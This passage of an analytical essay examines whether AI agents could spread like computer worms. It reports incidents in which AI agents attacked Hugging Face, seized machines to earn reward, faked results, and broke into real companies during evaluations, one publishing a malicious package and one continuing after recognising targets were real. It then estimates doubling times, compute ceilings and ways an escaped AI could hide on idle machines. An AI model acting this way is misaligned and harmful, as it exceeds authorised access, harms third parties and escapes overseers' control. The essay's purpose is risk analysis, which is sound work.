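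Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the model probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no tool for setting it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and earned a reward. This resembles the habit of the agent that kept collecting keys, but here the habit was breaking through barriers rather than accumulating machines.

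OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in its test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. If that preliminary result holds up, the attack is a poor guide to how the same models behave in ordinary use. The result would matter less for an agent that had escaped with its weights, because the agent could then run under any instructions it chose.

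The evidence on motive depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second model in the attack. The investigators used it because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, and the questions it and the investigators agreed on left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

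### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that hosted the tests.

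The case that looks most like spreading involved Mythos 5. The model found that a fictional company's setup instructions for programmers named a nonexistent software package, so it wrote a malicious package under that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

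Those 15 systems installed and ran the package, but they did not run Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic reports that no model in any of the incidents copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on the registry, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. This was a small instance of an AI seeking resources without being instructed to, and Mythos 5 stopped once it no longer needed the money.

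In one of the other two incidents, which spanned four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In the other, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

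Anthropic concludes that it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and that faulty set-up was more to blame than the models' values. That is reasonable for the runs in which a model believed real systems were fake. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after the mistake had become clear. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and had not yet arranged an outside review by METR.

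PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest incident dated from April. An agent that broke in with basic techniques and was trying to stay might have had weeks or months to make further attempts.

### Frequency, unreported cases and more capable systems

Anthropic's total of 141,006 counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic did not say how many of these also put a tempting real target within reach. The six runs, about one in 23,500, therefore cannot be used to calculate how often Claude breaks into real systems when it can. The Hugging Face figures are just as hard to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5 per cent joined the attack, but over 90 per cent of those already on the message board did. The 700 attackers also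 read the same messages and persuaded one another, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence.

Developers can miss incidents they aren't looking for. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log them systematically. Most of what is known about the two intrusion cases comes from security tests, in which developers remove the usual safeguards and ask models to hack. A review of such tests might never reveal an agent that quietly used spare computing power during office work.

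The record of known incidents would also omit any agent that hid its tracks well. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked commands or results. All the fakes they found were small, obvious attempts to fool the scorer, and subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

The cases also give mixed evidence about how more capable systems would behave. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests that it might be the last. Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models stopped by itself, which is consistent with better models behaving better, but says that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to be confident. A more capable agent would also solve more of its tasks honestly and so have less reason to cheat. But when a task is impossible, extra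 ability would mainly give the agent better ways out of its test environment.

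## How fast computer worms and botnets have spread

None of the agents in those incidents set up a copy of itself on someone else's machine, but much simpler programs have spread to hundreds of thousands of machines within a day. Researchers have documented how fast several of these outbreaks grew, how far they spread and what stopped them.

### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared in July and barely spread. Its random-number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses, which other copies had already attacked. A version without this mistake appeared on 19 July. It infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak of more than 2,000 a minute, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002),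 which used records of the worm's probes to unused addresses.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to the worm's traffic at one site. For the infected share of vulnerable machines, a, the solution is

a(t) = e^(r(t − T)) / (1 + e^(r(t − T))),

where r is the number of machines that one copy infects per hour at the start, and T is the time at which the worm holds half of the vulnerable machines. The best fit had r at 1.8 and T at 16:54 UTC, which means that the population doubled every 23 minutes at first. On this curve the worm held 0.5 per cent of the vulnerable machines at 14:00, 17 per cent at 16:00, 88 per cent at 18:00 and over 99 per cent at 20:00. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, used different data and also found exponential growth until about 16:30, followed by a slowdown.

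Code Red had therefore nearly run out of targets before midnight, when it was programmed to stop spreading. When it started again on 1 August, r was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines by then. But Moore and colleagues checked a sample of the machines directly and found that only 32 per cent had the patch before the worm returned, rising to 64 per cent afterwards. The direct check is better evidence, and suggests that many owners acted only after the second outbreak had begun. Another worm, Code Red II, then used the same flaw and held back the original for a time.

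The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, months after Microsoft released a patch. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single 404-byte packet. Unlike Code Red, Slammer did not have to wait for a target to respond before sending its attack, so each copy's speed was limited mainly by its internet connection. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each copy infected about seven machines a minute at first and that the population doubled every 8.5 seconds.

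Those two figures do not quite agree. At seven infections a minute, 8.5 seconds is the time one copy takes to infect one machine. New copies start infecting others immediately, so the population would double in about 5.9 seconds. The same researchers' 37-minute doubling time for Code Red seems to have the same problem. Starting from one copy at 10:00 and doubling every 37 minutes, the worm would have infected half of the 359,000 machines by about 20:45, almost four hours later than the fitted curve shows. With a doubling time of 23 minutes, it would have reached half by about 16:45.

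A worm that picks addresses at random infects machines at a rate of roughly

r = (addresses tried per hour) × (vulnerable machines / all addresses).

Code Red and Slammer chose their targets from about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each copy of Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second, which works out to 3.3 infections an hour. Each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 a second, which works out to about 4 infections a minute. Both calculated rates are within a factor of two of the estimates from the outbreaks. Slammer spread over a hundred times faster than Code Red, despite having fewer potential victims, because each copy tried so many more addresses.

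Slammer soon sent so many probes that its copies slowed one another down. After about three minutes, its total traffic levelled off at 55 million probes a second because many networks had no capacity left. If 75,000 copies shared that traffic, each was sending about 730 probes a second, less than a fifth of the early rate. The congestion slowed the worm's growth, but it still infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 74,856 infected addresses. Many networks blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections.

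### Mirai and Kimwolf

In 2016, the Mirai malware built a botnet from cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Each infected device looked for more devices and tried ten passwords on each one, chosen from a list of 62. It reported any success to a central server, and a separate program then installed Mirai on the new device. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reports that Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

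"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, the average over the 20 hours in which Mirai grew from one device to 64,500. But its growth slowed during that period. Between the tenth minute and the twentieth hour, it doubled only about two and a half times, or once every eight hours. Slow devices, a weak method of guessing passwords or a bottleneck at the installation servers may explain why Mirai spread more slowly than earlier worms.

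The Mirai botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. In late November one group of Mirai's operators added an attack on a different weakness in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000 before falling to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The German telephone company Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, and the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 per cent between September and February. Antonakakis and colleagues take falls of this size as a sign that some network operators intervened. Restarting a device also removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again.

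Mirai's author had published its source code in September, and competing groups soon ran their own versions. Mirai killed rival malware on the devices it infected, including other versions of Mirai. Much of the competition was therefore over already infected devices, and a group could gain devices without increasing the total number infected.

Kimwolf, which appeared in 2025, infects mainly cheap Android television boxes. It had about 800,000 devices by mid-October, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* estimates that it had more than 1.8 million in early December, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported more than two million in January. The October and December figures imply a doubling time of about six weeks, but they come from different organisations and are only roughly comparable. Kimwolf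 also shared devices and infection scripts with an older botnet, Aisuru, run by the same group, so some of its early growth came from machines the group already controlled.

Kimwolf grew so large because its operators exploited weaknesses in residential proxy services, which send their customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes. This gave the operators access to television boxes that other botnets could not reach. Chris Formosa of the network company Lumen described these boxes to CyberScoop as "an untapped population of bots". He also said that the seizure of a rival botnet, Rapper Bot, had cleared the way for Kimwolf and Aisuru.

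Starting in early October, Lumen blocked more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the operators restored service within hours of the early blocks. In December, after others had disabled Kimwolf's control addresses at least three times, the operators began publishing new addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, which no single company can take down. QiAnXin XLab then saw only about 200,000 active devices a day. The operators had moved the other devices to servers that the firm could not observe, so the drop does not show that owners had cleaned them.

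The US Justice Department disrupted the Kimwolf botnet's infrastructure in March 2026, according to VPN Central's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals*. The effects of such operations do not always last. CyberScoop reported that IPIDEA, a large proxy network, recovered nearly half its strength within hours of a coordinated takedown in January and later grew beyond its previous size to about 10 million addresses.

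### The share of connected computers that each outbreak reached

Counting internet addresses can greatly overstate the number of infected machines, because internet providers often give a device a new address. Over seven months, researchers saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, though no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at a time. The table uses estimates of devices where they exist. The shares are based on assumed totals of 100 million connected computers for 2001 and 2003 and a billion connected devices for the later botnets. These totals are deliberately low, so the shares are more likely to be too high than too low.

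| Outbreak | Estimated size | Early doubling time | Rough share of connected machines | What slowed or reversed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | 23 minutes | 0.4% | Few vulnerable machines left, then a built-in stop; later patching and a rival worm |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | 6 to 8.5 seconds | 0.08% | Congestion, then few vulnerable machines left |
| Mirai | 600,000 | 75 minutes, averaged over 20 hours | 0.06% | Few devices with factory passwords, then patching and action by network operators |
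| Kimwolf | 2 million | No reliable figure | 0.2% | Repeated takedowns, with uncertain lasting effect |

Code Red and Slammer infected nearly every machine that their methods could reach, but those machines were a tiny part of the internet. The Morris worm of 1988 infected an estimated 10 per cent of internet hosts, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*. The internet was much smaller then, and this informal estimate is weak evidence.

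Botnets reach a larger share of devices when counted together. Lumen tracks nearly 20 million addresses a day in more than 30 groups of malicious proxy botnets, which would be 2 per cent of a billion devices if every address were a separate device. An AI worm that could use all the methods these botnets depend on could start with far more potential victims than Kimwolf had, but most would be weak household devices that together have little computing power for AI.

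### Sending a model instead of a packet

An AI worm that carried its own model would have to send far more data than any of these programs. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about 134 million times the size of Slammer's packet. The last column below assumes that the number of infected machines doubles with every transfer, that the worm has a complete list of vulnerable machines, and that breaking in and starting the model take no time.

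| Connection speed | Time to send Slammer | Time to send the model | Time for the model to reach a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 microseconds | 7 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 32 microseconds | 72 minutes | 24 hours |
| 20 megabits per second | 0.16 milliseconds | 6 hours | 5 days |

In a 2004 simulation, a worm like Slammer that carried a list of targets reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds, according to an abstract reproduced in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*. A worm carrying a large AI model could not come close to that speed over current connections.

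The size of the model would still not make the worm slow compared with real outbreaks. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about as long as Mirai's average doubling time, and at 1 gigabit per second it takes less than a third of Code Red's doubling time. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter would cut these transfer times to a quarter, probably with some loss of ability. In Palisade's chain of rented machines, each hop took nearly an hour with a model of this size.

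The transfers would also use a lot of network capacity. Sending the 54-gigabyte model to 75,000 machines would take about 4 million gigabytes of traffic, as much as Slammer's probes produced in two days at their peak. Networks can carry far more today than in 2003, so this would probably not clog the whole internet, but it could overload a company's connection or attract its administrators' attention. If copies downloaded the weights from a public library, the machines already infected would send less data, but each new machine would still have to receive the whole file.

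### Limits that an AI worm could escape

Code Red and Slammer each exploited a single flaw, so each ran out of targets once it had infected the vulnerable machines. The Nimda worm of 2001 spread in at least five ways, including through back doors left by Code Red II, and survived for months. Mirai briefly grew to at least twice its size when its operators added an attack on routers, and Kimwolf grew by reaching devices that other botnets had missed. People devised all these methods, but an AI worm might find new ones as it spread, as Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm did.

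This ability would raise the ceiling and make it less certain. An AI worm would also be less vulnerable to the takedowns used against Kimwolf if each copy could plan its own attacks without orders from a server. This advantage would disappear if copies on weak devices depended on one powerful machine to run the model.

But a language model takes longer to consider a target than a conventional worm takes to send a packet. Slammer found a victim in roughly one of every 57,000 addresses it tried. An AI worm that spent a minute on each random address would need about 40 days per victim. It would do better to search with a fast conventional scanner and use the model only on promising machines. The number of infections per hour would then depend on how many such machines existed and how often the model could break into them. Data from the old outbreaks don't measure either one.

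A television box does not have enough memory to run a large model, however many security flaws an AI worm could exploit. Rival AI worms could also compete for the suitable machines, as Mirai's operators competed for cameras.

### Defenders who also use AI

If each copy of a worm infects r machines an hour early in an outbreak, defenders can stop the growth by removing copies after an average of less than 1/r hours. That limit was 33 minutes for Code Red in July 2001 and under nine seconds for Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that defences against such worms had to be automatic. A worm that took an hour to install a large model would give defenders more time, but still too little for a person to investigate every alert. Automated defenders, including AI systems, could plausibly respond within an hour if they were allowed to disconnect machines.

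An AI worm could try to avoid detection by spreading more slowly. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that a worm hidden in normal traffic could infect 10 million or more machines without the burst of scanning that exposed Code Red. An AI worm might imitate normal traffic better than a fixed program could, but transferring its weights would be harder to hide.

Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws before a worm exploited them. However, Code Red and Slammer succeeded because many owners had not installed patches that Microsoft had already released. Writing patches faster with AI would not have solved that problem, though installing them automatically would have helped. If an AI attacker found a flaw nobody else knew about, defenders would have no patch and would have to rely on detecting the intrusion.

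AI is likely to help some defenders much more than others. A data centre has staff who can install patches, watch the network and shut down accelerators. The owner of a cheap television box may not know that it needs an update, and its manufacturer may not provide one. Internet providers can block infected customers, as some did during Code Red, but a false alarm cuts off a customer who isn't infected. An AI worm might therefore survive for a long time on household devices, but to gain much computing power it would have to get into data centres, where operators have more ways to find and remove it.

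## How much computing power exists and how much an AI could use

Data centres hold most of the hardware that can run a large model, and a few companies own most of those data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

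Other counts are similar. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the total had passed 15 million, and Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025. The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled during 2025, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 45 million by October 2026. Because that figure is an extrapolation, 20 million is safer for calculations.

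Even the 20 million figure is approximate. Epoch AI's ownership data omit accelerators bought before 2022, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. The conversion to H100-equivalents compares the chips' maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory, and that the conversion is most accurate for training. Running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the total is only a rough guide to how many copies of an AI could run.

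Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's newsletter puts their share at about two-thirds. The five companies rent many of these chips to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the vast majority of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to other companies, and that a mixed group of other customers owns a significant minority of the world's chips.

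Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have used slightly more. An AGI that controlled all the chips a leading developer used would have about a tenth of the world's accelerators. Three or four doublings would give it the rest, but it would have to take those machines from other companies.

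Concentrated ownership could help or hinder an AI that tried this. An intruder who gained control of Google's management systems could in principle reach a quarter of the stock, whereas no single break-in would reach a quarter of the world's television boxes. But five companies with large security teams can warn one another and disconnect machines much faster than millions of households can. Cloud companies also keep their customers' machines separate, so a password stolen from one customer would normally open only that customer's share.

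### What one copy needs

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade Research's chain of rented machines, has 54 gigabytes of weights. An H100 accelerator usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit on one and leave 26 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Palisade ran the model on a single A100, the H100's predecessor.

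GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model from Anthropic's copying test, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware. Holding one terabyte takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The table treats every H100-equivalent as one such chip and ignores the extra memory that a running model needs.

| Model | Size of the weights | Fewest accelerators | Sets of weights that 20 million accelerators could hold |
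|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 | 20 million |
| GLM-5.2 compressed to 4 bits | 372 GB | 5 | 4 million |
| GLM-5.2 at exactly 1 terabyte | 1,000 GB | 13 | 1.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 at 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 19 | 1.1 million |

The number of copies could be much higher than the number of sets of weights, because a server can load the weights once and run many copies side by side, each with its own task and working memory. If each copy of the 27-billion-parameter model needed one gigabyte of working memory, the 26 gigabytes left on the accelerator would be enough for 26 copies. The first copy on a new machine therefore takes up much more memory than each of the next few. All the copies share the chip's speed, so their number is a poor measure of how much work they can do.

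Nobody knows how large the first AGI would be. Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, considers self-replication by a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos infeasible at present because it would take too many resources. That argument is good for office networks and households but weaker for data centres, which have many servers with enough accelerators to run a very large model.

### Phones, PCs and television boxes

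Three tests of Google's Gemma 4 26B show how widely ordinary hardware varies. The model is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, which makes it easier to run on slow machines. Anthropic ran it on 15 television boxes, and Findley ran it on an old storage server from his basement (*Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist's tests on accelerators that data centres had thrown out.

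| Hardware | Tokens per second | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes together | 0.39 | $825 |
| One 13-year-old server without an accelerator | 5.2 | Under $300 |
| Two used V100 accelerators | Over 70 | $437, without the rest of the computer |

The old server did the work of about 200 television boxes, and the two discarded accelerators did the work of more than 2,600. These ratios are rough because the testers may have compressed the model differently.

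Anthropic based its estimate of about 40 H100s on Kimwolf, a past botnet. Five ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each would have as much computing power as a botnet of 2 million boxes. According to volny.centrum.cz, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with each copy spread across 15 devices. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens per second, as much as 520 copies running at 100 tokens per second.

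A billion boxes of this kind would have at most the computing power of 20,000 H100s, or 0.1 per cent of the accelerator stock. Many household devices are more powerful. A hobbyist's program runs a 9-billion-parameter model on a PlayStation 4, a games console from 2013, at 31 to 39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model*. The developer compressed the model to about 4.5 gigabytes to make it fit, and the owner must first remove the console's software restrictions.

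Phones and PCs could add up to much more. A recent high-end phone can do perhaps a hundredth as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a billion of them would in theory match 10 million H100s, half of the accelerator stock. But phones overheat under constant load, their owners would notice the battery draining, and most of them could hold only a small model. Laptops have much the same problems, although desktop PCs with graphics cards for gaming would be more useful to an AI.

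The carrying capacity therefore depends heavily on the size of the model. For a model with 9 billion parameters, it might be hundreds of millions of copies, mostly on consumer devices. For GLM-5.2, consumer devices would add almost nothing unless many of them could share one copy. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's researchers, the smallest model that can complete the copying process is still too large for cheap devices to run. If small models improve enough to close this gap, the number of possible copies will jump, but each copy will still be small and slow. An AGI would benefit from this only if somebody could make an AGI that small.

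### Why a scattered model runs slowly

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. In Anthropic's test, each of the 15 television boxes held two layers of the model. Each box sent its result to the next, and the last box had to finish before the first could start on the next token. Adding boxes made room for a larger model but did not make it run faster, because the boxes worked in turn. A group of boxes can process several passages at once, with each box working on a different one, which raises total output but does not finish any single passage sooner.

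Memory speed sets another limit, because a chip has to read every weight it uses to produce a token. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read the 54 gigabytes of weights in Qwen3.6-27B about 62 times a second. A PC that reads its main memory at 50 gigabytes per second produces less than one token per second. The H100 can also use each weight it reads for dozens of instances at once, which makes its advantage in total output even larger.

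Network delay slows token generation further. The accelerators in one server exchange data within millionths of a second. If a message between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, fifteen boxes in different homes would spend 0.75 seconds per token waiting for messages. Anthropic's boxes took 2.6 seconds per token, presumably over a local network, so spreading them across a country would cut their speed from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens per second.

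For a very large model, the delay is prohibitive. GLM-5.2 would need at least 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes each, even if none of that memory went to the operating system. At 50 milliseconds per message, the delays alone would come to 12.5 seconds per token, or about three and a half hours for a passage of 1,000 tokens. All 250 boxes would also have to be switched on at the same time. If each one were available 99 per cent of the time, all of them would be available only 8 per cent of the time. Spare boxes with the same layers would fix this but would require more memory.

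Combining machines works much better when they are few, powerful and close together. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes an experiment that joined an Nvidia desktop machine to an Apple one. Together they ran a small model 1.9 times faster than the Nvidia machine alone and 2.8 times faster than the Apple machine alone. An AI that had broken into a company's office workstations might combine them in a similar way.

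Splitting also makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who helped write "Understanding the Mirai Botnet", told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that calling these models self-replicating "is somewhat of a misnomer" because they are divided among devices. A group of 15 boxes that runs one model has to capture 15 more to reproduce, which takes about 33 attempts if 45 per cent succeed. At the same success rate, a worm that fits on a single device needs about two.

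### Many copies or one faster mind

Most of the extra machines an AI could capture would give it more copies, not a faster mind. How much the copies help with a task depends on how much of the task they can do at the same time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the limit in the 1960s. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n copies finish the task faster by a factor of

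speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a project would take one copy of the AI 100 hours. Ninety-five of those hours are work that can be divided among copies, and the other five are steps that each depend on the one before. With 1,000 copies, the divided work takes under six minutes, but the other steps still take five hours. A million copies would save less than six minutes more. No number of copies could finish the project more than 20 times faster than one copy.

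| Copies | 50% parallel | 95% parallel | 99% parallel | 99.9% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 999 |

If 95 per cent of a task can be done in parallel, going from 1,000 copies of the AI to 2,000 speeds up the work by less than 1 per cent. Even a small risk of discovery could outweigh that gain.

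Unlike extra copies, a faster mind also shortens the steps that have to happen in sequence. One copy that thinks 100 times faster finishes the whole 100-hour project in an hour, provided that it doesn't have to wait for anything else. A developer can speed up a model somewhat by spreading it over more accelerators inside a server, since each chip then has fewer weights to read, but the gain shrinks as the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. Further speedup requires faster chips or a better algorithm, and an AI wouldn't get either by capturing a million PCs.

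But Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed task, and an AI with more machines could take on more tasks. Attacking a million servers, writing to a million people and testing a million candidate drugs in simulation are almost entirely parallel, so a million copies of the AI could do close to a million times as much as one.

Copies can also help with a single hard problem by trying different approaches. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and 1,000 make success almost certain. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. If the problem is beyond the model's ability, no number of attempts will solve it.

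### How long it would take to fill the hardware

Suppose an AGI starts as a single copy, and each copy needs eight accelerators, the number in one ordinary AI server. To occupy 20 million accelerators, it would need 2.5 million copies, or about 21 doublings. If every copy produced another in 54 minutes, as in Palisade's chain, without failures or losses, the AGI would occupy the world's accelerators in about 19 hours. At three days per doubling, consistent with the "few days" that TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* gives for a worm on household devices, the expansion would take about two months.

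Most of the possible ceilings are much lower than 20 million because an AI could reach only some of the machines. The next table shows the effect of this limit.

| Share of accelerators within reach | Copies at the ceiling | Doublings | At 54 minutes each | At 3 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,500,000 | 21.3 | 19 hours | 64 days |
| 10% | 250,000 | 17.9 | 16 hours | 54 days |
| 1% | 25,000 | 14.6 | 13 hours | 44 days |
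| 0.1% | 2,500 | 11.3 | 10 hours | 34 days |

Each tenfold cut in the ceiling shortens the time to reach it by only about three hours in the fast case and ten days in the slow one. If the stock has already grown to 45 million, filling it would take about an hour longer at Palisade's pace. Someone who knows how quickly a population is doubling can therefore predict roughly when it will reach the ceiling, even with a poor estimate of the ceiling itself. The population's final size is much harder to predict, and it matters more for what the AGI could do.

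The times in the table are also for pure exponential growth. On a logistic curve, the population would have filled only half of the available hardware by then. Reaching 99 per cent would take nearly seven more doubling times, or about six hours in the fast case and 20 days in the slow one.

The 19-hour figure is a best case for the AGI in other ways too. It assumes that each copy needs eight accelerators but spreads at a speed measured on a model that needs one, and a larger model takes longer to send. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the full weights of GLM-5.2 would take more than three hours, though connections inside a data centre are often far faster. The figure also assumes that a vulnerable server is always available. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that Palisade's public simulator makes the same assumption. In the simulator, Claude Opus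 produces 13,000 replicas within 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. If each replica needed eight accelerators, the 13,000 replicas would occupy about 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, and the AGI would have to find all those servers, break into them and keep their owners out.

### Idle and unwatched machines

Epoch AI's figures cover who owns and uses accelerators, but not how busy the accelerators are. The leading AI developers use less than half of the stock, and other companies run their own models on the rest. Accelerators are expensive, so owners have good reason to keep them working. Still, demand falls at night, operators keep spare machines in case others fail, and a server waiting for requests may do nothing for minutes at a time.

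Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of accelerators are idle at any moment and that an AI could use a tenth of those without anybody noticing. It would have 200,000 accelerators, enough to run 25,000 copies of itself at eight accelerators each. That is only 1 per cent of the stock, but 25,000 copies would be a very large population of AIs outside human control. They would also have to keep moving between machines, because owners would want their idle ones back when demand rose.

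An AI's power use might reveal its presence. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. Bringing 200,000 idle accelerators up to full load could therefore add as much as 130 megawatts. An operator would probably notice this increase at a single site. Spread over 500 sites, the increase would be about a quarter of a megawatt per site, which could pass for an ordinary customer's work. The firewall that exposed ROME's mining detected unusual network traffic, not the extra work on the accelerators.

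Copying the weights would be harder to hide. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the traffic would almost certainly expose such an AI, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In the same article, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, warns that a rogue AI could soon copy itself to "thousands of computers around the world" and that nobody would then be able to shut it down. Both could be right, because O'Reilly's objection is strongest against an AI that has to make hundreds of thousands of conspicuous transfers, while Ladish's scenario requires only a few thousand successful ones, to perhaps a thousandth of the world's accelerators or less.

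Household devices are the easiest to use unnoticed, but their owners have some defence. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai malware, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. If the devices recovered at a steady rate, the number of infections halved every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without notification.

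An AI worm that doubled every three days before removals would still grow under the quarantine, doubling about every two weeks. One that doubled every four days would slowly shrink under quarantine but grow without it. Anthropic's set-up times suggest a doubling time of two to four days for its smaller model, so internet providers might or might not be able to contain such a worm with the methods that worked against Mirai. This calculation assumes the worm is as easy to remove as Mirai.

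## The economics of paying for or stealing computing power

An AI that paid for its computing power would give the machines' owners a reason to keep it running. Whether it could grow this way depends on how much a copy costs to run, how much that copy can earn, and how long the AI can keep renting machines without legal standing.

In July 2023 METR proposed a threat model for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR's framework does not require the agent to steal its own weights. An agent could instead pay its developer for access to the model as a customer, though the developer could then stop it by closing the account. In November 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication",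 which is harder to stop. METR found no decisive barrier to this scenario but gave it lower priority.

### What a copy costs

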